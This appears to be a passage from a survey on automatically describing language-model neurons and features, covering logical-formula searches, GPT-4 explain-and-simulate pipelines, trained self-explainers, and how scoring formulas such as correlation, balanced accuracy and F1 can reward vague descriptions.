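A rule can also refer to meanings if someone has labelled the data beforehand. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) use a dataset in which every input is labelled for many concepts, and search for the formula combining these labels that best matches a neuron. They first classify the neuron as active or inactive on each input. They then score a formula by taking the inputs where the neuron is active or the formula is true, and computing the share where both hold. If a neuron is active on 600 inputs, a formula is true of 500, and 300 are in both groups, the score is 300/800, or 0.375.

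The search begins with single concepts and keeps the ten highest-scoring ones. It then uses AND, OR and NOT to add another concept to each, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a set length. For one neuron in an image model, the best single label was "bullring", with a score of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts scored 0.17 and showed that the neuron responds to sports grounds in general, though not to football fields.

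Mu and Andreas's language experiment used an older, non-transformer model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The labels recorded which common words and parts of speech occurred in each sentence, and how many words the two sentences shared. They also added an operator that expands a word to include the five words closest to it in meaning. Many neurons followed crude rules. One was active mainly when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not, and its activity pushed the model towards answering "contradiction".

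A high score doesn't guarantee an informative formula. Of the four language neurons that Mu and Andreas show side by side, the highest-scoring, at 0.586, is the one they label "unclear". Its formula requires a noun in the first sentence and excludes a few words, such as "sleeping" and "nobody", from the second. Nearly every pair of sentences in the dataset probably satisfies this. When a formula is true of almost every input, its score is close to the share of inputs on which the neuron is active, so it scores well for any neuron that is active more than half the time. Comparing each formula's score with the score of a formula that is always true would reveal such cases.

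The labels also limit what the search can find. The search gave one image neuron the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas could see that the neuron detects vertical rails, but the dataset had no label for them. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) has models produce the labels so that users can add any concept, but the rule is then only as reliable as the labelling model.

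The search can also miss the best formula because it keeps only ten candidates at each step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) proposes a method that is guaranteed to find the best formula and shows how to calculate the number of possible formulas. With the image dataset's 1,105 concepts and three logical connectives, there are about 12 billion combinations of three concepts.

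The image formulas also describe only the strongest 0.5% of activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) therefore divides a neuron's activations into several ranges and searches for a formula for each.

### Rules for other parts of the model

Much of the rule extraction since 2025 has dealt with units other than feed-forward neurons. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoder features of the attention heads in GPT-2 small. They derived rules from the model's weights, such as "activates on 'then' if 'If' came earlier", and reported that around 100 such rules describe most of the features well. The rules fit less well in higher layers.

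Friedman and colleagues also found absence rules, in which a word elsewhere in the text suppresses the feature. One feature activates on "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, unless "twitter" also appears. A reader of the top examples would probably miss this, because the suppressing word is absent from them. To confirm the effect for features in the first layer, the researchers put one to four copies of a suppressing word in front of texts that activate a feature. The average activation fell further with each copy. Neuron to Graph cannot express such exceptions, because once a path matches, nothing else in the text can cancel the prediction.

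*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) also covers attention heads, in models up to Llama-3B. It approximates heads with short programs, then runs the model with the programs in their place. For a substantial fraction of heads, this changed the model's behaviour only slightly. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) converts whole transformers into programs, but only ones trained on artificial tasks, such as checking whether a string has equal numbers of two symbols. The rules in *XNNTab* (2025) describe autoencoder features in networks that process tables of data.

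*Darkness Visible* (2026) presents the feed-forward neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small as a short program with 27 named neurons, which determine how the layer processes a token. The other 3,040 or so neurons, about 99% of the layer, remain unexplained.

*Semantic Regexes* (2025) defines a small formal language for describing a model's features by meaning as well as by exact text. The language has separate elements for exact tokens, forms of a word, semantic categories and the surrounding context. Descriptions written in it are more uniform and easier to compare. But a program can directly match only the exact tokens and word forms. To decide whether a word belongs to a semantic category, it needs a prepared word list or another language model.

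### The "press" neuron as a rule

A rule that matches prefixes ending in "press" would cover 21 of the 25 top prefixes for the "press" neuron from the 2021 study, and adding "switched" and "news" as alternatives would cover 24. But the longer rule would still miss the news topic that the student noticed. It wouldn't match prefixes ending in "journalists" or "reporters", which a neuron for news should also respond to. Neuron to Graph wouldn't test those words, because it never replaces the final token.

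Because the rule is explicit, a program can also find every "press" in the corpus, run the model on those prefixes and count how often the neuron doesn't activate, which the top prefixes can't show.

The rule would probably fail if we counted what else activates the neuron. If this neuron is typical of its model, it is active on at least ten million prefixes. If one token in 10,000 is "press", the word occurs about 10,000 times in the training text. Even if the neuron responded every time, those occurrences would make up no more than 0.1% of its activations, far below the 95% that Voita and colleagues require. "Ends in 'press'" could still be a good rule for the strongest activations, but it would have to state an activation threshold.

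Part-of-speech labels would extend the rule slightly. A program that tags parts of speech could separate "the press" from "to press" and show which use activates the neuron more, which the top 25 prefixes didn't reveal. The news topic is harder to capture, because any list of news words will omit some and include others, such as "paper" and "report", that often have nothing to do with news. Explicit rules take little compute to run and anyone can check them exactly, but they work best when a neuron responds to particular wording, so they are better suited to a model's lower layers than to its upper ones, where topics and meanings matter more.

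## Having a language model write the description

A language model can write descriptions that explicit rules cannot capture, such as "press/news related", and can judge whether a text fits them. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 for both tasks on every neuron of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Most later methods keep the same basic structure.

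### Describe, simulate, compare

Atkinson and Feucht (2024) set out the method in *Automated Interpretability*, their notes for a university course. It has three steps:

1. Show GPT-4, as the explainer, the texts that activate a neuron most, together with the activation at every token, and ask for a short description.
2. Give GPT-4, now as the judge, only that description and some other texts, and have it predict the activation at each token. Bills and colleagues call this simulation.
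3. Compare the predicted activations with the real ones. The score is the correlation between the two series, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in step and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The Decoder quotes one of the descriptions, "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". The judge doesn't see the real activations, so a good prediction has to come from the description.

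Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, reran OpenAI's code and describe what the explainer receives. The program searches 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens from the model's training data and picks the five with the highest activations. (Atkinson and Feucht give 50,000 and 20.) It then writes out each excerpt with one token per line, followed by a tab and the activation, rescaled to run from 0 to 10. With invented numbers, a short excerpt would look like this:

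```
He      0
told    0
the     1
press   10
```

The prompt also contains a few worked examples that pair other neurons' excerpts with descriptions. The program uses ten texts for the scoring, five that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones.

OpenAI reports in its announcement of the work that a further round of revision raised the scores. GPT-4 generates possible counterexamples to its own description, the program runs GPT-2 XL on them, and GPT-4 uses the resulting activations to revise the description. If the first description were "press/news related", GPT-4 might generate sentences about journalists and about bench presses. A neuron that responded to the sentences about bench presses but did not respond to those about journalists would be responding to the word "press" rather than to the topic of news.

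### How GPT-2 XL's neurons scored

OpenAI acknowledges that the "vast majority" of the descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons score poorly, and Choi and colleagues give the average score as 0.151. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, the descriptions captured more than half of the variance in activation (a correlation above about 0.71) for only 5,203 of the 307,200 neurons, or 1.7%.

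Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) report in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, score at least 0.8. OpenAI found most of these neurons uninteresting, and Lee and colleagues note that the thousand highest-scoring neurons are mostly in the early layers. Scores are generally lower in later layers, as was the precision of Foote and colleagues' graphs.

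Scores improved only slowly as the explainer became more capable, and Atkinson and Feucht report that they fall sharply as the subject model grows. OpenAI suggests that the later layers of large models may be harder to describe. The drop is a problem because the method is meant for models much larger than GPT-2 XL.

Low scores could mean that GPT-4 writes poor descriptions, or that most neurons have no short description to find. Bills and colleagues tried to get around the second problem by looking for directions, which are weighted mixtures of the neurons in a layer. They started with a random mixture, then repeatedly had GPT-4 describe it and simulate its activations, and adjusted the weights to bring the real activations closer to the simulated ones. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons.

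The comparison favors the directions, because the procedure adjusts them to raise their scores and leaves the neurons unchanged. It still shows that GPT-4 could describe and simulate some units well, so the explainer and judge can't be the only reason for the neurons' low scores.

OpenAI lists further limits. A neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, or to one that people have no word for, and neither fits into a short description. The descriptions cover only a neuron's input, so a neuron that activates on full stops would get the same description whether it made a capital letter more likely or kept count of sentences. The method finds correlations and not the mechanism behind them, so even a high-scoring description could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. The procedure also needs a lot of computation.

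### Easier prompts and open explainers

Text with a number after every token is hard for people to read, and Lee and colleagues tested whether it is also hard for explainers. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same excerpts in OpenAI's format and in four simpler ones, then used a version of GPT-3.5 to score the descriptions by simulation. Five of the researchers also rated descriptions from 1 to 5 while looking at the neuron's activations, without knowing which format had produced each description.

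| Format | Tokens per prompt | Score, GPT-3.5 | Score, GPT-4 | Rating, GPT-3.5 | Rating, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token with its activation (OpenAI) | 2,338 | 0.096 | 0.121 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| Plain text, then a list of activating tokens | 959 | 0.125 | 0.124 | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| Brackets around activating tokens | 886 | 0.113 | 0.124 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| Brackets and list | 1,032 | 0.124 | 0.119 | 4.20 | 4.35 |
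| Brackets and list with activations | 1,360 | 0.109 | 0.122 | 3.84 | 4.31 |

The scores are for randomly chosen neurons, and the ratings are for neurons whose original descriptions had scored above 0.35. GPT-3.5 did clearly better with all four simpler formats. With GPT-4, the differences between formats are too small to be sure of.

The project's web page gives neuron 818 in layer 36 as an example. When prompted in OpenAI's format, GPT-3.5 described the neuron as responding to words about financial markets and economic conditions, and raters gave that description 1.4. When prompted with the list of activating tokens, it identified the preposition "to", and raters gave that description 4.8. The excerpts may well have been about finance, but listing the activating tokens makes it much harder to mistake the excerpts' topic for what activates the neuron.

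With OpenAI's format, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as the explainer raised the average rating from 3.49 to 4.37, but the simulation score for the same class of neurons fell from 0.242 to 0.228. Either the judge was too weak to make use of the better descriptions, or the raters preferred descriptions that sounded better but were no more useful for predicting activations. The raters checked each description against the texts that activate the neuron most, and a description that is too broad or too narrow can still seem to fit those texts.

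OpenAI's format is still in use. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automated descriptions, offers a version that its developers changed in May 2025. This version also gives the explainer a list of the next words that the unit makes most likely, and an instruction to leave out openings like "phrases related to".

Paulo and colleagues adopted the simpler style in their open pipeline for autoencoder features. They show each excerpt whole, put double angle brackets around the activating tokens, and list the strength of each activation after the excerpt. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, illustrates the format with three excerpts in which the brackets enclose "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". The excerpts have little else in common, so the brackets make it easy to see that the feature responds to idioms.

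Under its instructions, the explainer should concisely describe what the examples share. It can ignore uninformative examples and shouldn't focus on listing important tokens. This last instruction suits features that respond to a meaning, but it could lead the explainer to generalise about a neuron that responds to one particular word, when naming the word would be more accurate.

The explainer is Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download. Larger explainers scored higher than smaller ones, but descriptions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a proprietary model, were not much better than Llama's. Paulo and colleagues say a prompt designed for Claude might have changed this. Asking the explainer to reason step by step took longer and didn't significantly improve the descriptions.

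The same pipeline gave neurons significantly lower scores than autoencoder features. Keeping only the most active neurons at each token raised their scores, but not to the level of the features. Ye and colleagues had found almost no difference when they compared the two by hand, but they looked only at the ten texts that activated each unit most. Paulo and colleagues test descriptions over the whole range of activations. The two results could both be right if neurons look about as consistent as features at their highest activations but respond to a wider mix of text at lower ones.

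### Picking the best of many descriptions

An explainer can give a different description each time, even for the same neuron. Choi and colleagues used this variation to describe Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

1. Divide the corpus into three parts. In the first, find the texts that activate each pole of each neuron most strongly.
2. Show the explainer, GPT-4o-mini, between 10 and 20 of these texts, with double braces around the strongly activating tokens. Add one worked example from OpenAI's neuron puzzles, a set of 19 invented neurons with known answers.
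3. Repeat this with different selections of texts and different worked examples to obtain a pool of candidate descriptions.
4. Have a judge use each candidate to predict activations on 25 texts from the second part of the corpus, of which 20 activate the neuron strongly and five are random. Keep the candidate with the highest correlation.
5. Train the explainer further on the winning descriptions, so that it writes better ones at the first attempt.

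Scoring so many candidates with a large prompted model would have been too slow, so Choi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to read a description and a text and output a whole number from 0 to 10 for each token. Training this judge required accurate descriptions, which they were still trying to obtain. They trained a first judge on randomly picked candidates for about 2,000 neurons, used it to rank the candidates for another 2,000, and trained the final judge on the top-ranked candidates.

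The average score of the best candidate rose quickly over the first few samples and then more slowly. A curve fitted to the results for up to 25 candidates correctly predicted the results for up to 50. Choi and colleagues improved scores further by training GPT-4o-mini on the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. They estimate that the untrained version would need 150 candidates to match the trained version with 50. They used the trained version, with 25 candidates per pole, to describe the whole model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 8,000 of those descriptions scored slightly higher than the trained GPT-4o-mini.

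For 100 random neurons, the winning descriptions scored an average of 0.61 on texts from the third part of the corpus, which had not been used to select them. OpenAI's average was 0.151, but much of the difference comes from how the two groups scored descriptions. When Choi and colleagues replaced their trained judge with a larger Llama model that they only prompted, as OpenAI had done with its judge, the average fell to 0.38. The two groups also studied different models and used different texts. The trained judge may give higher scores because it is better at using accurate descriptions, but Choi and colleagues warn that it might also have learned links between wording and activation that no human reader would make.

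Their experiments support two of the earlier findings about prompts. Both judges gave lower scores to descriptions written from OpenAI's format of tokens and activations than to those written from marked text. Step-by-step reasoning also made the descriptions worse. Choi and colleagues suspect that reasoning makes the candidates less varied, which leaves less to choose from.

The decline with depth didn't recur in the same form. Average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again.

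### How descriptions go wrong

Choi and colleagues print five of the candidates for the positive pole of neuron 8883 in layer 31, the last layer:

| Candidate description | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or questions about quality | 0.08 |
| Delimited terms, particularly technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
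| Terms related to technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

They also print four of the texts that activate it, all of which contain the letters "ab" or their Cyrillic equivalents. The first is a notice in capitals telling shareholders what they "WILL BE ABLE" to obtain. The second is a software bug report with the status "NOTABUG". The third is a Russian text that repeatedly uses *nabor* ("set"), and the fourth is an Italian sentence about black holes that contains "stabilito" ("established"). The four texts have no topic or language in common.

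The description about official documentation fits some of the examples, such as a notice to shareholders and a bug report, but the neuron isn't responding to whether a text is official documentation. Predictions based on this description had almost no correlation with the neuron's activations.

"Delimited terms" is too broad. It probably refers to the braces that the researchers put around the activating tokens, so the explainer was partly describing its own prompt. "Technical or context-specific words" covers so much text that it hardly narrows down where the neuron will activate.

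The description about stability is too narrow, and it describes a similarity in spelling as one in meaning. It fits "stabilito" and presumably other words containing "stab", but it doesn't predict a response to "NOTABUG". The description about capital letters is closer, but it is too narrow because it leaves out lower-case letters and too broad because it includes an "A" or a "B" on its own.

If the explainer had produced only one description, it could have been any of these. Even the winning description is a list of fragments, and the reader has to work out the rule. Some fragments, such as "EB" and "aty", don't contain "ab", so either the rule is broader than it looks or the explainer included a few fragments by mistake.

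Picking the highest-scoring description removes the worst candidates, but high-scoring descriptions can be wrong too. Huang and colleagues checked 300 of OpenAI's descriptions, all with scores of at least 0.8. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that activates the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether it fits the description. The neurons responded to 64% of the phrases that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered half of the text that activated the neurons.

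Descriptions of individual neurons show both kinds of error. GPT-4 had described one neuron as responding to days of the week. The neuron responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another neuron, described as responding to reflexive pronouns, responded to "themselves" but not to "herself", and also activated in a sentence about a doorknob.

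The test is strict because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a response. OpenAI's descriptions were based on the strongest activations, so some of the text they missed may have activated the neurons only weakly. The strict threshold doesn't explain the other error, though, because a neuron that does not activate at all on "Thursday" does not respond to days of the week in general.

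Such a description can still score above 0.8 because of how the scoring texts are chosen. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as "2000 and 2001". The judge would make a mistake only if "2001" appeared in one of the scoring texts. The five strongest texts were chosen because they contain "2000", and the five random ones will hardly ever contain "2001". Choi and colleagues' 25 texts have the same weakness. While using their descriptions to investigate the model's errors, they found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

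Near misses would expose errors of this kind, as would OpenAI's counterexamples if GPT-4 generated the right ones. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) reported two years later that automated descriptions of autoencoder features were still too broad. It uses a similarity measure to find sentences that are close to the activating ones but leave the feature inactive, so that a description has to exclude them.

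### Explainers that read the vector

All of these explainers work from text. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained explainers to describe a feature from the vector that defines it, without seeing any text that activates it. They prompt the explainer with a question about which inputs activate a certain direction at a certain layer, and insert the vector where the direction's name would go, in place of a token's usual vector.

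The subject model is Llama-3.1-8B. An existing set of autoencoders provides about 131,000 features for each layer's residual stream, and Neuronpedia has a description of each feature. Li and colleagues trained the explainers to reproduce these descriptions and held back 1,550 features, 50 per layer, for testing. One explainer was a copy of the subject model, and the others were different models. Explainers whose vectors differed in length from the subject model's also needed a converter, a table of weights that translates the subject model's vectors into their format.

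Li and colleagues expected a model to describe its own internals better than another model could. They had a language model grade, from 0 to 1, how closely each new description matched the one from Neuronpedia, and also scored the descriptions by simulation. They then tested whether the explainers could describe two kinds of vector that were absent from the training: the whole residual stream at a token, and the difference between the residual streams for two inputs, such as sentences about Paris and Rome.

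| Explainer | Match with Neuronpedia | Simulation: features | Simulation: whole stream | Simulation: differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the subject model) | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, converter trained beforehand | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, converter started at random | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
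| Qwen3-8B, converter started at random | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

The copy of the subject model did better than Qwen3-8B on every measure. It also did better than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B on most of them, and by a wide margin on the unfamiliar kinds of vector. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals.

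The results for Llama-3-8B suggest a simpler explanation. It is a different, earlier model in the same family, yet it described Llama-3.1-8B as well as the copy did. An explainer seems to do well when it represents information in a similar way to the model it describes, and Li and colleagues find that performance rises with this similarity. Training the converter beforehand raised the 70B model's score on the whole residual stream from 0.13 to 0.34, so at least part of its disadvantage came from translating between the two models' representations. A better converter might close more of the gap.

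A copy of the subject model also learns from fewer examples than Qwen3-8B does. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the training data, the copy reached 71% of its final match with Neuronpedia and 80% of its final simulation score on features. Qwen3-8B reached 35% and 24%. This could make it practical to write careful descriptions for a small sample of features and have a trained explainer describe the rest.

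The quality of those first descriptions limits what the explainer can learn. On the held-out features, Neuronpedia's descriptions had a simulation score of only 0.43, compared with 0.45 for the explainer trained on them. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise in the descriptions, some of which training apparently averages out. Training could not average out an error that most of the descriptions share, such as being too broad.

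The experiments also don't show that the method works for neurons. In early tests, explainers had trouble with features from outside the residual stream, possibly because Li and colleagues inserted the vectors into the residual stream. A gated neuron also reads its input through two vectors, so there is no single direction to insert.

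## Scoring a description against the neuron

An explainer will write a description of any neuron, even one whose activating texts have nothing in common, so researchers need a score to decide which descriptions to trust. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that nearly all published scores compare two lists of numbers: the neuron's activation on each text or token, and a rating of how well that text or token fits the description. A person, a language model or a labelled dataset can supply the ratings. Researchers also have to choose the texts and the formula for comparing the lists, and a poor choice of either can give a bad description a high score.

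### Simulation and its cheaper substitutes

The simulation score of Bills and colleagues is the correlation between simulated and real activations. If aᵢ is the real activation at token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the score is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

Suppose a neuron's activations on "He told the press" are 0, 0, 1 and 10 (again, invented numbers). A judge that predicts 0, 0, 0 and 8 scores 0.995. A judge that also predicts 8 for "told", perhaps because the description mentions reported speech, scores 0.53. Halving every prediction would leave both scores unchanged, because the score depends on whether the peaks are in the right places and not on their overall scale.

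Producing a number for every token is slow and expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 autoencoder features this way, with 100 excerpts each, would cost $18,700 if Llama 3.1 70B predicted one token at a time. A shortcut from Bills and colleagues gets all the predictions in one pass and cuts the cost to $3,600, but it needs probabilities that providers of the leading proprietary models don't release.

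Paulo and colleagues argue that much of this effort is unnecessary for sparse features. Such a feature is inactive on almost every token, so knowing only when it is active captures most of the variation. Two of their tests, which take less compute, therefore need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the judge reads the description and five excerpts in random order, and predicts whether each excerpt activates the feature. In fuzzing, each excerpt has brackets around some of its tokens, and the judge assesses whether every bracketed token fits the description. The bracketed tokens activate the feature in some excerpts but not in others. The score in both tests is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives about 0.5.

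The embedding score uses a small model to turn the description and each excerpt into vectors, then ranks the excerpts by how similar they are to the description. The surprisal score uses a language model to compute each excerpt's probability twice, once after the description and once after the placeholder "Various unrelated sentences", and ranks the excerpts by how much the description raises their probability. Each score is an AUC, the chance that a random activating excerpt ranks above a random inactive one. The probabilities behind the surprisal score come from the scoring model, and nothing in the subject model changes, so Feldhus and Kopf seem mistaken in calling surprisal a proxy for a feature's causal impact.

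Paulo and colleagues compared the scores on 800 descriptions of features from Gemma 2 9B. They also had people rate 81 descriptions against 700 excerpts on a four-point scale, from "not related to the text" to a full account of the activating tokens. The table gives rank correlations, which equal 1 when two scores put the descriptions in the same order.

| Score | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings |
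|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | – | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | not given | 0.15 | 0.34 |

Fuzzing scores match human ratings at least as well as simulation scores do, at a fifth of the cost or less. With only 81 rated descriptions, the gap between 0.69 and 0.60 could be chance. Some of the disagreement between simulation and the other scores comes from the model used as the simulating judge. On a smaller set of 100 features, replacing Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in that role raised the correlation between simulation and fuzzing from 0.69 to 0.75, and brought the other scores closer to simulation too.

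One feature shows why the scores disagree. It activates on "is" in phrases like "This is needed because", and its description mentions verbs that link a subject to additional information. The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the judge could recognise a bracketed "is" as a linking verb. It scored 0.43 on detection, slightly worse than guessing. Linking verbs occur in a large share of English excerpts, so the description does little to help the judge decide which whole excerpts activate the feature.

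Another description, about web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. For fuzzing, the judge only had to distinguish bracketed parts of web addresses from other bracketed tokens. For simulation, it had to predict which parts of an address activate the feature, which the description doesn't specify. A high fuzzing score is therefore evidence that a description identifies the right kind of token, but it may still omit much about when that token activates the feature.

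### Why balanced tests flatter vague descriptions

Detection and fuzzing normally use equal numbers of activating and inactive excerpts, although most neurons and features are inactive far more often than active. In an invented example, a neuron activates on 40 of 1,000 passages, and its description matches 50 passages, 30 of which activate the neuron.

- Precision is the share of matching passages that activate the neuron: 30/50 = 0.60.
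- Recall is the share of activating passages that match: 30/40 = 0.75.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67.

The overlap score that Mu and Andreas used for their logical formulas would be 30/60, or 0.50. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this score and F1 always rank descriptions in the same order, so researchers can use either one to compare them.

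On a balanced test, a judge that follows the description perfectly gets 75% of the activating passages and 98% of the inactive ones (940 of 960) right, so its accuracy is about 86%. That seems much better than a precision of 0.60, although both scores are for the same description and neuron.

The difference arises because a balanced test leaves out most of the passages that match the description without activating the neuron. There are 20 of these among the 960 inactive passages. A test that uses all 40 activating passages includes only 40 inactive ones, so on average it contains fewer than one of the 20. In that test, 30 of about 31 matching passages activate the neuron, so the description appears to have a precision of 97%.

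A balanced test can even rank a worse description above a better one. Suppose a vaguer description of the same neuron matches 200 passages, including all 40 that activate it.

| Measure | Original description | Vaguer description |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Correlation over all 1,000 passages | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on a balanced test | 86% | 92% |
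| Correlation over 25 activating and 25 random passages | 0.74 | 0.85 |

(The correlations treat the neuron as either on or off.) The vaguer description scores higher on the balanced test, even though four in five passages that match it don't activate the neuron. It also scores higher in the last row, which approximates the usual sample for simulation, half strongly activating text and half random text. A program that used either test to choose between the descriptions would choose the worse one.

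The problem grows as the neuron activates more rarely. If it activated on 40 of 100,000 passages and the original description made mistakes at the same rates, balanced accuracy would still be 86%. But the description would match about 2,100 passages, and only 30 of them would activate the neuron, a precision of 1.4%.

This affects the median detection score of about 0.74 that Paulo and colleagues report, because most of their features are rarely active. A description could reach that score by matching 58% of the activating excerpts and 10% of the others. If the feature activated on one excerpt in 100, only about one in 18 of the excerpts matching the description would activate it. The real error rates may be lower, but the score alone isn't enough to determine them.

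Publishing the results for activating and inactive excerpts separately would let anyone who knows how often a feature activates calculate the precision. But 100 inactive excerpts are too few for rare features. Even if the judge made no mistakes on them, the true rate of false matches could be as high as 3%. For a feature active on one excerpt in 1,000, precision could then be as low as about 3%. A reliable estimate needs either far more random text or a deliberate search for near misses.

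### Which formulas pass a basic check

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring formulas by making correct descriptions worse. They started with a list of the inputs that fit a neuron's correct description. In the missing-labels test, they deleted a random half of the list to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they added random inputs until the list was twice as long, to imitate a description that is too broad. A usable score should drop in both tests.

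They set a low bar for passing. A formula passed if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of neurons. They tested the formulas on real units in eight settings, across image and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched their descriptions perfectly. The table shows how often the score dropped for the real units.

| Score | Half the matches missing | Twice as many matches |
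|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, ordinary sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |

Only five formulas passed every test: ordinary correlation, the overlap score that Mu and Andreas used, F1, cosine similarity (correlation without subtracting the averages), and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every cut-off.

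Most of the failures involved neurons that rarely activate. If a neuron activates on one text in 1,000 and its description is perfect, adding one false match for every true one lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67 but balanced accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995, because the false matches are a small share of the inactive texts. For simulated neurons active on more than 10% of inputs, every formula except recall passed the extra-labels test. Balanced tests are therefore less misleading for neurons active on a tenth of the text or more than for sparse autoencoder features. Many neurons in the 2021 model seem to be that active.

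Checking a description only against the top activating texts measures recall, which failed at every frequency. A description as vague as "English text" would fit nearly all 25 of a neuron's top prefixes. Oikarinen and colleagues say this check is popular because human raters need to read only the top texts, whereas the other formulas require judgements on many texts, most of them unrelated to the description.

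The result for correlation also bears on most published simulation scores for neurons, including those of Bills and colleagues and of Choi and colleagues. The formula is sound, but these groups applied it to samples of mostly strongly activating text. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones, and found that this sampling made correlation behave more like recall. Researchers could keep using such samples, which save money, if they weighted each text by how common its kind is in the corpus.

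Tests that generate new text have the opposite bias. A language model writes examples that fit the description, and the researchers treat every text in an existing dataset as not fitting it, although some do. Most scores used with these tests ignore these mislabeled texts, so they also tend to fail to detect when a description is too narrow.

A formula can pass both tests and still have flaws. Cosine similarity passes, but adding the same constant to all of a neuron's activations can change its value considerably. Nor is failing a test always serious. Oikarinen and colleagues took units whose correct descriptions they knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier, and measured how reliably each formula ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, scoring 0.88 out of 1. The version with strongest and random inputs scored only 0.66, but balanced accuracy scored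 0.80, close to F1's 0.81. The incorrect descriptions in this experiment were of other concepts, which are probably easier to rule out than a slightly broader version of the correct description.

### The 2023 audit of GPT-4's descriptions

The mismatch between simulation scores and F1 had already appeared when Huang and colleagues audited GPT-4's high-scoring descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. The error rates they found amount to an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. They used generated sentences only to measure precision and existing text to measure recall, which avoided some of the bias of using generated text alone. When they paired descriptions with random neurons, F1 was zero, so GPT-4's descriptions did contain real information about the neurons, but they were much less accurate than simulation scores above 0.8 suggest.

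Within this group, the simulation score had almost no correlation with F1 (−0.1), so a user could not have improved accuracy much by picking the highest-scoring descriptions. All the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow tends to weaken any correlation.

Huang and colleagues also asked whether several neurons with similar descriptions might represent a concept together. They trained a simple classifier that used a weighted sum of the neurons' activations to recognise text that fits a description. With the 16 neurons whose descriptions were closest to the one under test, F1 rose to 0.73. But 16 random neurons from a layer reached 0.69, so most of that score came from combining many neurons rather than from choosing them by their descriptions.

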